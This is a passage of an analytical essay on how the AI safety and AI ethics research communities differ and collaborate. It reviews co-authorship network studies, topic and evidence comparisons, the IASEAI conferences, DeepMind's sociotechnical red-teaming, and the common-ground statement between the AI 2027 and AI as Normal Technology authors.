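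A government could instead make the two communities share expertise by requiring one assessment that covers both kinds of harm. The early drafts of the EU's code would have come close to this by requiring signatories to test the same model for whether it could help someone build weapons and whether it could cause large-scale discrimination. Few teams have the expertise to test for both. Under the final code, a signatory can meet the compulsory requirements without consulting anyone who studies discrimination.

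## What publication records show about collaboration

Three studies have used publication records to compare the two communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, maps who co-authors papers with whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the papers are about. Silva, with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, examined how fast each literature has grown and what evidence it uses.

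The results of the three studies seem to conflict, partly because each team drew the line between safety and ethics differently. Safety and ethics researchers mostly write with people in their own community, and their papers use very different evidence, yet those papers are becoming more alike.

| | Papers compared | Source | What puts a paper on one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 | Twelve conference series, 2020–2025 | The keywords in it |
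| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555 | FAccT and AIES since 2018; safety papers and preprints from an earlier collection and a list of laboratories and researchers | Where it came from |
| Silva | 6,408, out of 69,290 screened | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | A language model applying written definitions |

### Links between co-authors

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 conference papers. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. In their network, each point is an author, and a link joins two authors who have written a paper together. They left out everyone with only one paper in the collection, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564.

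Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. It was 83.1% for the whole network, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. An overall rate higher than both of its parts looks like a mistake, but the figures are consistent. Each group's rate counts every link between the groups, so those links appear in both, while the overall rate counts them once. For every 100 links between the groups, the published rates imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics:

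Safety = 277 / (277 + 100) ≈ 73.5%

Ethics = 214 / (214 + 100) ≈ 68.2%

Overall = (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

Whether 83.1% is high depends on what chance would produce. Every link has two ends, so these 591 links have 1,182 ends, of which 654 (55.3%) belong to safety researchers and 528 (44.7%) to ethics researchers. If people chose their co-authors at random, the share of links within a group would be:

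Expected by chance = 0.553² + 0.447² ≈ 51%

The assortativity coefficient puts the observed rate on a scale where 0 is random mixing and 1 is complete separation:

Assortativity = (0.831 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) ≈ 0.66

The 51% and 0.66 figures were calculated from the paper's three published rates and do not appear in the paper itself. They suggest that the communities are about two thirds of the way from random mixing to complete separation.

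Raw percentages can mislead in comparisons between fields, because chance produces far fewer links within a group when there are many groups. In *Closing the Gap*, the blogger bradleclerc compares the 83.1% with a study of Brazilian science in which 64.8% of collaborations stayed within one discipline, but warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. If Brazilian science had ten disciplines of equal size, chance would give 10%, and 64.8% would mean an assortativity of about 0.61, nearly as much separation as between AI safety and AI ethics.

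Roytburg and Miller also built a second network, of papers, linking any two that shared an author. Homophily there was 71.2%, and the same arithmetic gives an assortativity of only about 0.40. Safety papers had slightly more links to ethics papers than to other safety papers. A few prolific people may account for much of this, since an author with two papers creates one link and an author with twenty creates 190. The best-connected people do seem to connect the communities more than others do. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the author network, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%.

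### Comparison with shuffled networks

A null model is a scrambled version of the data that shows what result to expect if the feature under study made no difference. Roytburg and Miller used two. One keeps the network as it is and shuffles the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other keeps each author's number of links but changes whom they link to. Over 1,000 runs of each, the observed homophily was clearly higher than either model produced, so the network's shape alone does not explain it.

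Their other headline results also look weaker when compared with the null models. They report that the top 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities, and conclude that contact depends on a small elite. When the community labels are shuffled, the top 1% still lie on 52.9% of those paths. The difference is statistically significant but only about five percentage points. Most of the concentration would exist even if the labels meant nothing, because in almost any field some people have far more co-authors than others.

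A similar pattern appears within AI safety. *What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post by social science doctoral students, mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that a small group of people with several affiliations held the network together. The students compare the field to a trading zone between universities, companies and other institutions. Their sample is narrow, and a commenter objected that it reflects what particular circles treat as essential reading. Still, the divide between safety and ethics probably doesn't explain this concentration, since it also exists within safety.

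The abstract of the co-author study wrongly attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of *papers*, whereas the table reports 88.1% for the top 5% of *authors*. The error remains in the version published in July 2026. With shuffled labels, the figure for authors is 86.4%, so the labels make even less difference here.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the communities extremely fragile. After they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths that ran through the top 1% fell to 0.0%, as it did in both null models. Paths between the communities remained, and the top 5% still carried 81.8% of them, so bradleclerc was wrong to conclude that connectivity between the communities "drops to zero". Roytburg and Miller write that the real network deteriorated much faster than the null models, but their table shows otherwise for the top 5%, whose share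 after 200 removals was 50.8% in the real network, 47.5% with shuffled labels and 18.3% with rewired links.

The last test measures the distance between authors. A co-author is one step away, a co-author's co-author is two, and so on. The table shows the share of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
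| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Of the pairs of researchers from different communities, 16.9% are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the community labels are shuffled. The shortfall is real, but two ethics researchers are even less likely to be connected within five steps than a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are. So some of the distance between the communities exists because ethics researchers are only loosely connected to each other.

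The 21.5% baseline may also be too high. Shuffling labels within a fixed set of authors cannot change the average over all pairs, but the three observed rates average only about 18.6% if we weight them by the numbers of authors who work only on safety or only on ethics. The difference likely arises because the shuffle also gave labels to authors who work on both, who have probably written more and have more co-authors. Against a baseline of 18.6%, the shortfall would be less than two percentage points.

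### Who counts as a safety or an ethics author

About half of the people in the author network do not belong clearly to either side. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, then scored each author by combining their papers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27% matched only safety keywords, 22% matched only ethics keywords and 51% were "mixed". Only about 9% of authors with a single paper were mixed. People who publish more have more chances to use a word from the other list, so some authors may count as mixed only because they happened to use one.

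The 83.1% must include mixed authors, who match both safety and ethics keywords, although the paper describes it as the share of collaborations between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". Someone who matches only safety keywords cannot have written a paper with someone who matches only ethics keywords, because the joint paper would count for both of them. A network of only these people would have 100% homophily by definition. The count presumably assigns each mixed author to the nearer side.

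The keyword lists are debatable. "Explainability", "honesty", "testing" and "validation" are safety keywords, while "transparency", "copyright" and "AI in healthcare" are ethics keywords. A paper on explaining a rejected loan application would count as pure safety if "explainability" were its only match, and a fairness researcher who wrote it would count as a mixed author. The language model that filtered out irrelevant papers also classified each paper as safety or ethics, but the keywords determined each paper's side in the network.

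There is a subtler problem, which is that an author's label depends partly on the links. Imagine two people who have each written three papers, one of them together, and suppose that a coin toss decided whether each paper was about safety or ethics. Each person belongs to the side that most of their papers are on. For each of them, that is the side of the joint paper with probability 3/4, so the probability that they end up on the same side is:

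(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%

Nobody in this example prefers partners from their own side, yet homophily is 62.5% instead of 50%. Neither null model corrects for this, because both use labels that have already been assigned. A stricter test would shuffle the papers' subjects and then relabel the authors. The real network would probably still look sorted, since 83.1% is well above 62.5%, but the true gap is likely smaller than a comparison with 51% suggests.

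Even a perfect measure of sorting would not show why it occurs. People tend to write with colleagues from their own department and with their students, and neither null model accounts for this. A comparison with two neighbouring specialties that have never quarrelled, such as machine translation and speech recognition, would show how much separation is normal, but Roytburg and Miller did not make one.

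### Shared problems and converging text

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew the boundary more simply. They counted everything in the FAccT and AIES proceedings as ethics, which gave 1,775 papers. For safety, they extended an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, which gave 1,780. This captures much of the safety research that never reaches a conference, but also some general machine learning, because the laboratories include Google Research and Meta. One paper they cite as an example of a safety method is about training image models without labels.

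They first compared how often each word appears in the two collections. "Injustice", "recourse" and "facial recognition" are typical of the ethics papers, and "catastrophic", "backdoor" and "out-of-distribution" of the safety papers. This method is good at showing what is distinctive about each side, but it would find differences between any two collections.

To find what the collections share, researchers listed 60 kinds of risk for ethics and 56 for safety, then checked which papers from one field fitted a category on the other's list. They did the same for methods of reducing risk. Both fields study what happens when the data a system meets in use differ from its training data, though ethics papers focus on whether the system stays fair and safety papers on whether it still performs. Both also examine where training data came from, with ethics papers focusing on copyright and abusive material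 and safety papers on what a model memorises. People in both fields doubt that benchmarks measure what their makers say they measure, and they develop ways to learn what people value.

This is good evidence that the subjects overlap, but the exact boundaries are less certain. One person labelled all the papers from their titles and abstracts, and nobody checked the labels independently. The paper also lists machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data) first as a method used only in safety research and later as one used in both fields.

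The evidence of convergence comes from a program that turns each title and abstract into a long list of numbers, designed so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if the lists have nothing in common. For two very short lists, (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is:

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

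Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh averaged this over every pair of a safety paper and an ethics paper from the same year, and the average rose over time. Safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper, but ethics papers did not move towards the average safety paper.

They warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. A change of subject could also make the two communities' abstracts more similar. Older safety papers were often about robots or game-playing programs that learn by trial and error, and newer ones are often about chatbots. An abstract about a chatbot and its users will look more like a FAccT abstract than one about a robot will, whatever its authors think about fairness. The rise in similarity therefore shows that the two sides write about more similar things, but it is weak evidence that they have come to share concerns.

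Most of these papers don't discuss the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into four modes of engagement and also had a language model check whether each one refers to the other field or its literature. About 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers did, mostly in passing.

### Growth and kinds of evidence

Silva defined safety much more narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Silva put work on the reliability of narrower systems in a separate class. By this definition, the ten conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, although ethics papers also increased over the same period, from 318 to 1,213. The ethics share stayed between about 5% and 7% because the conferences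 nearly tripled in size.

Safety grew fastest after 2023, when its share was still 1.5%. Part of that growth is the growth of research on language models, since few of the systems in Silva's definition existed before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Ethics did not shrink overall, but its share at the machine-learning and language conferences fell to 4.2%, while safety's reached 6.4%. As with funding, these figures cannot show whether ethics would have grown faster without safety.

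Safety and ethics papers often appear at the same conferences. About 97% of the safety papers and 66% of the ethics papers appeared at machine-learning and language conferences, so their authors could have met there. The topics of the ethics papers differ by conference, though. At NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers are about privacy, much of which is mathematical. Ethics papers at FAccT and AIES deal more with governance, accountability and the participation of affected people. Many of the "ethics" papers in this count may therefore come from researchers outside the AI ethics community centred on FAccT and AIES.

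The table shows how often each literature used various methods and kinds of evidence. A paper can use several.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Ethics papers are about ten times as likely as safety papers to study people, but nearly nine in ten ethics papers do not. Automated metrics are the most common evidence in both fields. The table is stronger evidence of a difference in emphasis than of a division between studying machines and studying society.

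According to Silva, 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The safety share hardly changed as the field grew, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025. The earlier figure represents only 17 of 160 papers, so misjudging eight abstracts would move it by five percentage points. The share also varies widely by topic. Harm to people comes up in 2% of interpretability papers, 22% of papers that try to provoke bad behaviour in a model, and 46% of papers on auditing.

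Race is rare among the safety papers partly because of how the classes were defined, so Silva also recorded the vocabulary each abstract used to describe racial harm, whatever the paper's class. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 used the language of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at three small ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers, and only 30 appeared at the four machine-learning conferences. These counts are stronger evidence of a real difference than the class labels are.

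Catastrophic risk is almost as rare a topic in the safety papers as race. Of the 2,182 papers, 28 study deceptive models, ways to control models that might resist control, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Silva finds this surprising because safety researchers talk so much about catastrophe. The number is probably low because much of this research appears in preprints and company reports, which the count excludes. It also excludes workshops, where new topics often start.

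The labels are reasonably reliable, except on whether safety or ethics was important enough to a paper for it to stay in the study. Silva had a second language model repeat the work on a sample. The two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first screening, which decided whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, and on 85% in the judgment of importance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46 for the second judgment, because most papers passed and the models would often have agreed by chance. A person who reviewed the disagreements about importance sided with Silva's original model in 29 of 34 cases.

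### How the definition of safety changes the results

Silva matched 4,317 papers to Roytburg and Miller's data, and comparing how the two teams classified them shows how differently they use the word "safety". Each row below covers one of Roytburg and Miller's labels and shows where Silva's screening put the papers with that label. Roytburg and Miller count explainability as part of safety.

| Label in the co-author study | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability and explanation | None of these |
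|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two teams largely agree on which papers count as ethics. But nearly three quarters of the papers that the co-author study treats as safety don't count as safety under Silva's definition. They are often about robustness or explaining ordinary models. The 83.1% may therefore reflect how rarely ethics researchers write with robustness specialists more than how rarely they write with people who worry about losing control of AI. Neither study measures homophily for that narrower group, so it could be higher or lower.

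The definition also affects which literature looks larger. Over the whole period, Silva counts almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers, while Roytburg and Miller count about the same number of each. If Silva had included research on reliability, safety's share would have started higher in 2020, and its thirteenfold growth would probably have been smaller.

A paper like Karvonen and Marks's on hiring, which used interpretability to reduce racial bias in language models, would get a different label in each study. Roytburg and Miller would probably label it mixed, because it uses words from both of their lists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would count it as safety if it came from a laboratory or researcher on their list. Silva would probably count it as ethics, because Silva's rules put social bias in language models under ethics unless the paper treats it mainly as a danger of frontier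 models.

If safety researchers started to write about discrimination, Silva would count many of their new papers as ethics, so the share of *safety* papers that mention social harm would stay close to 11%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's method would register the same change as safety moving towards ethics. The two results are therefore compatible whether or not safety researchers are becoming more interested in social harm.

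### Similar text, separate authors

Suppose one team tests whether a chatbot gives abusive answers when users try to provoke it, and another tests whether it gives abusive answers to people who write in African American English. Their abstracts would share most of their vocabulary and would score as similar. But the first team might run 10,000 prompts through an automatic classifier, while the second asks speakers of the dialect to judge the answers, and neither team may have heard of the other. Similarity of text, co-authorship and type of evidence can therefore change independently.

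The studies also treat time differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report a trend in the text, whereas the 83.1% figure pools all the papers from 2020 to 2025, so collaboration could have risen throughout those years without the figure showing it. Roytburg and Miller could check this by calculating homophily for each year, although the early years would contain few safety papers.

All three sets of results are consistent with two communities that increasingly study the same systems but mostly work with different people. I would not draw a stronger conclusion, because researchers can learn from a talk, a dataset or a reviewer's comments without writing a paper together. Finding out whether they do takes interviews or a survey.

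These records are weakest on the group that the public quarrel was about. The co-author network leaves out preprints, where organisations such as METR and Redwood Research publish much of their work on dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection includes those organisations, but they did not count who wrote with whom. Building a co-author network from that collection would take fairly little work and would show how often people who publish at FAccT write with people who study loss of control.

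## What happened when the two communities tried to work together

Researchers proposed ways to reconcile the two communities well before the quarrels of 2023. The proposals differ mainly in how much agreement they require.

### Three proposals

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) argued that the two sides, which he called "presentists" and "futurists", had picked the wrong opponent. Many people on both sides care about what AI does to society, while many computer scientists build it for its intellectual interest and regard the consequences as someone else's job. Baum called the first group "societalists" and the second "intellectualists", and he wanted the societalists to stop fighting each other and win over the intellectualists. To illustrate this, he rewrote the passage in which Kate Crawford had called fear of superintelligence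 a distraction. In his version, the distraction is triumphant talk about AI as science, and the problems it hides include both discrimination and extinction.

Baum listed three things that societalists could do together: spread the norm that AI researchers should benefit society, work on technical problems that arise in both current and future systems (his example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*), and build expertise in government. He also suggested wording rules generally enough to still apply as technology changes, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". Both communities would accept that rule but disagree about what it required. His case for starting with present harms is also rather one-sided. He expected some people who came to care about them to later care about future generations, as many futurists had, and an ethics researcher could reasonably read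 this as a plan to recruit people to long-term concerns.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, asked only that each side take the other's work seriously. People worried about the distant future have a reason to follow today's research directions, policies and collaborations, because these could affect long-term outcomes. In return, they can offer forecasts and contingency plans to people working on current problems. Someone who audits hiring software could use a forecast of which decisions employers will automate next, though they may have little use for one about superhuman AI.

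The proposal in *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) required the least agreement. It used the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. One person might want outsiders to inspect a model because it could discriminate, and another because it could deceive its developers. Both can support a law giving inspectors access without agreeing on which danger is greater.

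Stix and Maas see such agreements as a stopgap. They acknowledge that the agreements are brittle, may produce only vague principles, and can cut short a debate that people need to have. The coalition against a federal ban on state AI laws relied on an agreement of this kind, but its members only had to oppose the ban. An agreement on access would be harder to maintain once the inspectors had to choose what to test in six weeks.

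### Four modes of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways to handle the disagreement. Suppose a ministry asks one researcher from each community how to test a chatbot that will advise people on welfare benefits.

- In radical confrontation, each tries to discredit the other, for instance by telling the ministry that the other does no serious research.
- In disengagement, each tests what they know about and avoids the other's concerns, perhaps in the name of neutrality.
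- In compartmentalised coexistence, they write one chapter on fairness and one on misuse. Nobody checks whether the filter against misuse blocks claimants who write in dialect.
- In critical bridging, they test the filter together and record what they still disagree about.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend critical bridging, mainly of research problems rather than worldviews. They suggest evaluations that both sides design, and workshops where opponents argue under agreed rules. But they define the modes of engagement partly by whether they lead to constructive integration or reproduce the division. A joint project that ended in a public row would presumably count as confrontation, so bridging could hardly fail under this definition.

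They also see some value in confrontation, because careful criticism can expose whose evidence counts as authoritative and which kinds of work funders consider worth paying for. They object to hasty blog posts and shallow exchanges on social media, which they think confuse newcomers and crowd out people with mixed views.

Another argument for confrontation applies when a compromise would give up the thing demanded. After *Gender Shades*, companies made face-analysis software more accurate for darker-skinned women. That helps people who wanted equal accuracy but not those who want the police to stop using such software, and it may hurt their cause by removing a reason for the police to be cautious. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence face a similar problem if they are offered better testing instead. When the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice made assessing discrimination optional,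 people who had wanted it to be mandatory lost that requirement.

Refusing to compromise is also risky, because the people who refuse may end up with nothing. They can still cooperate on some things, though. Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, signed the 2025 letters alongside safety groups about a year after she and Émile Torres published the TESCREAL argument. The four modes therefore describe what people do on a particular occasion better than they describe the people themselves.

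### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has tried to give the two communities a common venue. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that has joined it, the association grew out of the Bletchley summit. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a non-profit that November.

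It held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, as ICT4Peace reports. Geoffrey Hinton gave a keynote, and SRI's *The path to safe, ethical AI* lists Yoshua Bengio among the attendees. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* describes a mood of existential urgency. Russell compared humanity to passengers boarding an aeroplane that must stay in the air forever and has no safety standards. Margaret Mitchell, who had rejected the pause letter two years earlier, also spoke. Forrester includes her among the speakers who shared Russell's urgency, which would be a notable change if the summary is right.

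The second conference was larger. It took place at UNESCO House in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026, according to Werner (2026) in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI'26*, and Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reported more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. The programme included people from outside the safety community. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a session on human values and social norms with speakers from the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the human-rights group WITNESS. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has become an affiliate of the association, and CDAC Network's director sits on its council and chairs a working group on transparency and the "right to know".

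Safety people have had more influence over the terms. Russell is the association's president, and the Future of Life Institute has given it a good deal of money. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a grant of $1.85 million, and a second page with the same title (2026) lists another $1.95 million. Both grants are for general support, so the association can decide how to spend them, but it has some reason to keep the donor happy if it hopes for a third.

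The association has lasted longer than most earlier contacts between the communities. It has a yearly conference, affiliates and its own proceedings. In July 2026 the proceedings included *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the study that found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one community. But a conference mainly lets people exchange talks, and they may not go on to write papers or run tests together.

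### What participants thought

Bo and colleagues provide the best evidence because they recruited their 17 interviewees mainly from people who attended the 2026 conference. The interviewees liked having a venue for several disciplines. Yet one, a governance researcher, said that the community still reflected safety more than ethics because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another, a sociotechnical researcher, found the opportunities for bridging superficial and said they "didn't quite work this year". These are only two people's opinions, but neither person seems to have wanted the effort to fail. The second also said that social scientists should approach safety researchers rather than wait for an invitation.

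The survey covered more than the conference. Of the 93 respondents, 32 described their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical, 25 as governance and 10 as normative (philosophy and ethical theory). Technical researchers reported collaborating least, and their differences from the sociotechnical and governance groups were statistically significant. The normative group was too small to test.

These disciplines do not correspond to the two communities. "Technical" covered alignment, interpretability, model training and mathematical proofs, so someone who designs fairness algorithms would probably have chosen it. "Sociotechnical" covered psychology, the study of how people use computers, and empirical research on fairness. Most respondents (77 of 93) identified with more than one area.

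The sample also leans towards people who were already willing to meet the other community. Someone who thinks that community is worthless is unlikely to attend a conference with both "safe" and "ethical" in its name. Interviewees volunteered, and many had experience of research with human participants. Bo and colleagues suspect that the gap between disciplines would have been wider if the sample had included more sceptics, which seems right, though the size of the difference is unknown.

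Even so, one result is surprising. The survey asked people to rate four risks: programmers losing their skills, languages dying out, biased decisions by AI, and human extinction. The disciplines did not differ significantly in how serious they judged these risks to be, and people rated biased decisions and extinction as more serious than the other two. They disagreed more about methods. Respondents rated approaches that involve people, such as trying out a safeguard with users, and approaches that don't, such as an automated benchmark. If we read the statistical model in the usual way, sociotechnical researchers rated the approaches involving people 0.74 points more useful for a serious current risk, on a five-point scale. The other estimates follow by subtraction:

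Technical researchers, serious current risk = 0.74 − 0.32 = 0.42

Sociotechnical researchers, serious future risk = 0.74 − 0.33 = 0.41

Technical researchers, serious future risk = 0.74 − 0.33 − 0.32 = 0.09

Technical researchers slightly favoured studying people, even for a risk like extinction. Across all disciplines, respondents valued such research more than they practised it. They reported that the main obstacles were lack of time and money.

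### Grants, posts and training

The cost of studying people helps explain why researchers who leave a conference intending to work together may never do so. One person interviewed by Bo and colleagues put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Another had planned a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, at an estimated $300,000, but could not run it after losing a major grant. A funder that offers both communities the same small sum therefore gives them unequal opportunities.

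Bo and colleagues argue that technical names for grant programmes, such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, also discourage researchers from writing proposals for human research. However, an interviewee who reviews grant applications saw funders starting to include sociotechnical work. Another interviewee, a policy manager at a non-profit, said the organisation pays for student fellowships at universities so that the universities' ethics boards can supervise studies of people.

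Joint training seems to depend mostly on luck. Only some interviewees worked at institutions that supported exchange between disciplines. One doctoral student, whose supervisor was interested only in benchmarks and artificial general intelligence, planned to "shoehorn in" sociotechnical questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as women's work. A technical researcher thought that many people in AI safety doubt that much good research comes from traditional academia.

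Bo and colleagues recommend joint supervision, visiting posts and funded rotations, and want safety fellowships to add tracks for human research. These arrangements are probably still uncommon, since there would otherwise be little need to recommend them. A joint post would probably achieve more than another panel, because a researcher with two supervisors has to satisfy both with the same piece of work.

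### Sociotechnical testing at Google DeepMind

A company can combine the two kinds of expertise by hiring people with each. Google DeepMind has employed researchers who take a sociotechnical approach to safety, which treats a system's effects as the joint product of the technology and the people and institutions around it. Laura Weidinger, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and colleagues published a taxonomy of language-model risks at FAccT in 2022.

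The following year Weidinger and others proposed testing generative AI at three levels: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, testers would measure capability by counting its false answers, human interaction by checking whether users believe those answers and act on them, and systemic impact by looking for wider effects, such as patients in general losing trust in doctors. A chatbot with few false answers could still do badly at the second level if those few were the most persuasive. Most of the tests that the team reviewed measured only capability.

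In 2024 a DeepMind team applied similar thinking to red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into behaving badly. Because red-teamers left to themselves may all try the same few attacks, the team gave each person specific instructions, such as which rule to make the model break and which demographic group to target. People from inside and outside the targeted group then judged the model's replies, and when they disagreed, a third person considered both sides' reasons. Members of the targeted group tended to be more sensitive to harmful replies than outsiders.

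This comes closer to a trading zone than a shared conference does. It combined safety research's practice of attacking a model with ethics research's question of who is entitled to say that a reply is harmful. Either side could check the results by repeating the attacks. But one employer paid everyone, chose the rules that the testers attacked, and could decide what to do about the findings. The approach has also not spread far, at least in conference papers. Few of the safety papers in Silva's count studied people.

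### A statement of common ground

Some of the most public opponents have tried working together even though no employer required it. In April 2025 two widely read essays made nearly opposite predictions. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, predicted that AI would start automating its own research and transform the world within about a decade. "AI as Normal Technology", by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicted slower change, like that brought by electricity or the internet.

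Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to the safety community, but neither Narayanan nor Kapoor speaks for AI ethics. Narayanan is connected to that community through a textbook on fairness in machine learning that he wrote with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, who organised the first FAT/ML workshop.

The two teams expected little agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explained why a middle ground was hard to find, and AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* called the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". Members of the two teams had already debated each other in pairs. In July 2025, Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at CSET with Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini and one of the "AI 2027" authors. Participants looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote a first draft of what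 they did agree on, and the others edited it until it represented their views. Asterisk published the resulting eleven points that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Much of the agreement depended on how the two sides defined "strong AGI". They used the term for systems that can learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do nearly everything people do but faster and cheaper. The "AI 2027" side accepted that AI would be a normal technology before then, with a footnote about a possible transition period. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if anyone built and deployed such systems within a decade, their own view would have failed or stopped being useful. This concession is valuable because people rarely specify in advance what would prove them wrong. It was also fairly easy to make, since two people can agree on what follows from an event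 while disagreeing completely about whether it will happen.

The two groups still disagreed about when strong AGI would arrive. The three "AI 2027" authors gave median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

The policy points are the clearest example of what Stix and Maas proposed. Both teams supported independent audits during and after training, protection for whistleblowers, and legal safe harbours for outside researchers. Both opposed giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Their reasons for some of these positions differed. Narayanan and Kapoor think controls other than alignment will help manage AI's effects, while "AI 2027" expects those controls to fail against superhuman systems and so considers alignment essential.

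None of the eleven points mentions discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers who label data. The statement narrowed a dispute about how fast AI will progress, which is only one of the questions that divide the two communities.

The authors also promised to keep working together on metrics that would show early on which future was arriving. A similar project, CRUX, brings together people from universities, government, civil society and industry with differing expectations about AI. Its paper, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), argues for testing AI agents on long, messy tasks in the real world. None of the "AI 2027" authors is involved, so CRUX may be a separate effort.

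In CRUX's first test, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It made two errors, one of which needed human help. Kapoor and colleagues put the total cost at about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and most of the rest was spent on checking the app's status. They warned Apple a month before publishing, because the same method could flood the store with spam. In the second study, according to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), agents produced research papers that human graders rejected. The project's members had recorded their predictions before the runs.

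People with opposite expectations can both check a recorded prediction, much as the mathematicians and string theorists in Galison's example compared a number. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, helps fund CRUX's tests, which are led by two of the best-known sceptics of rapid progress.
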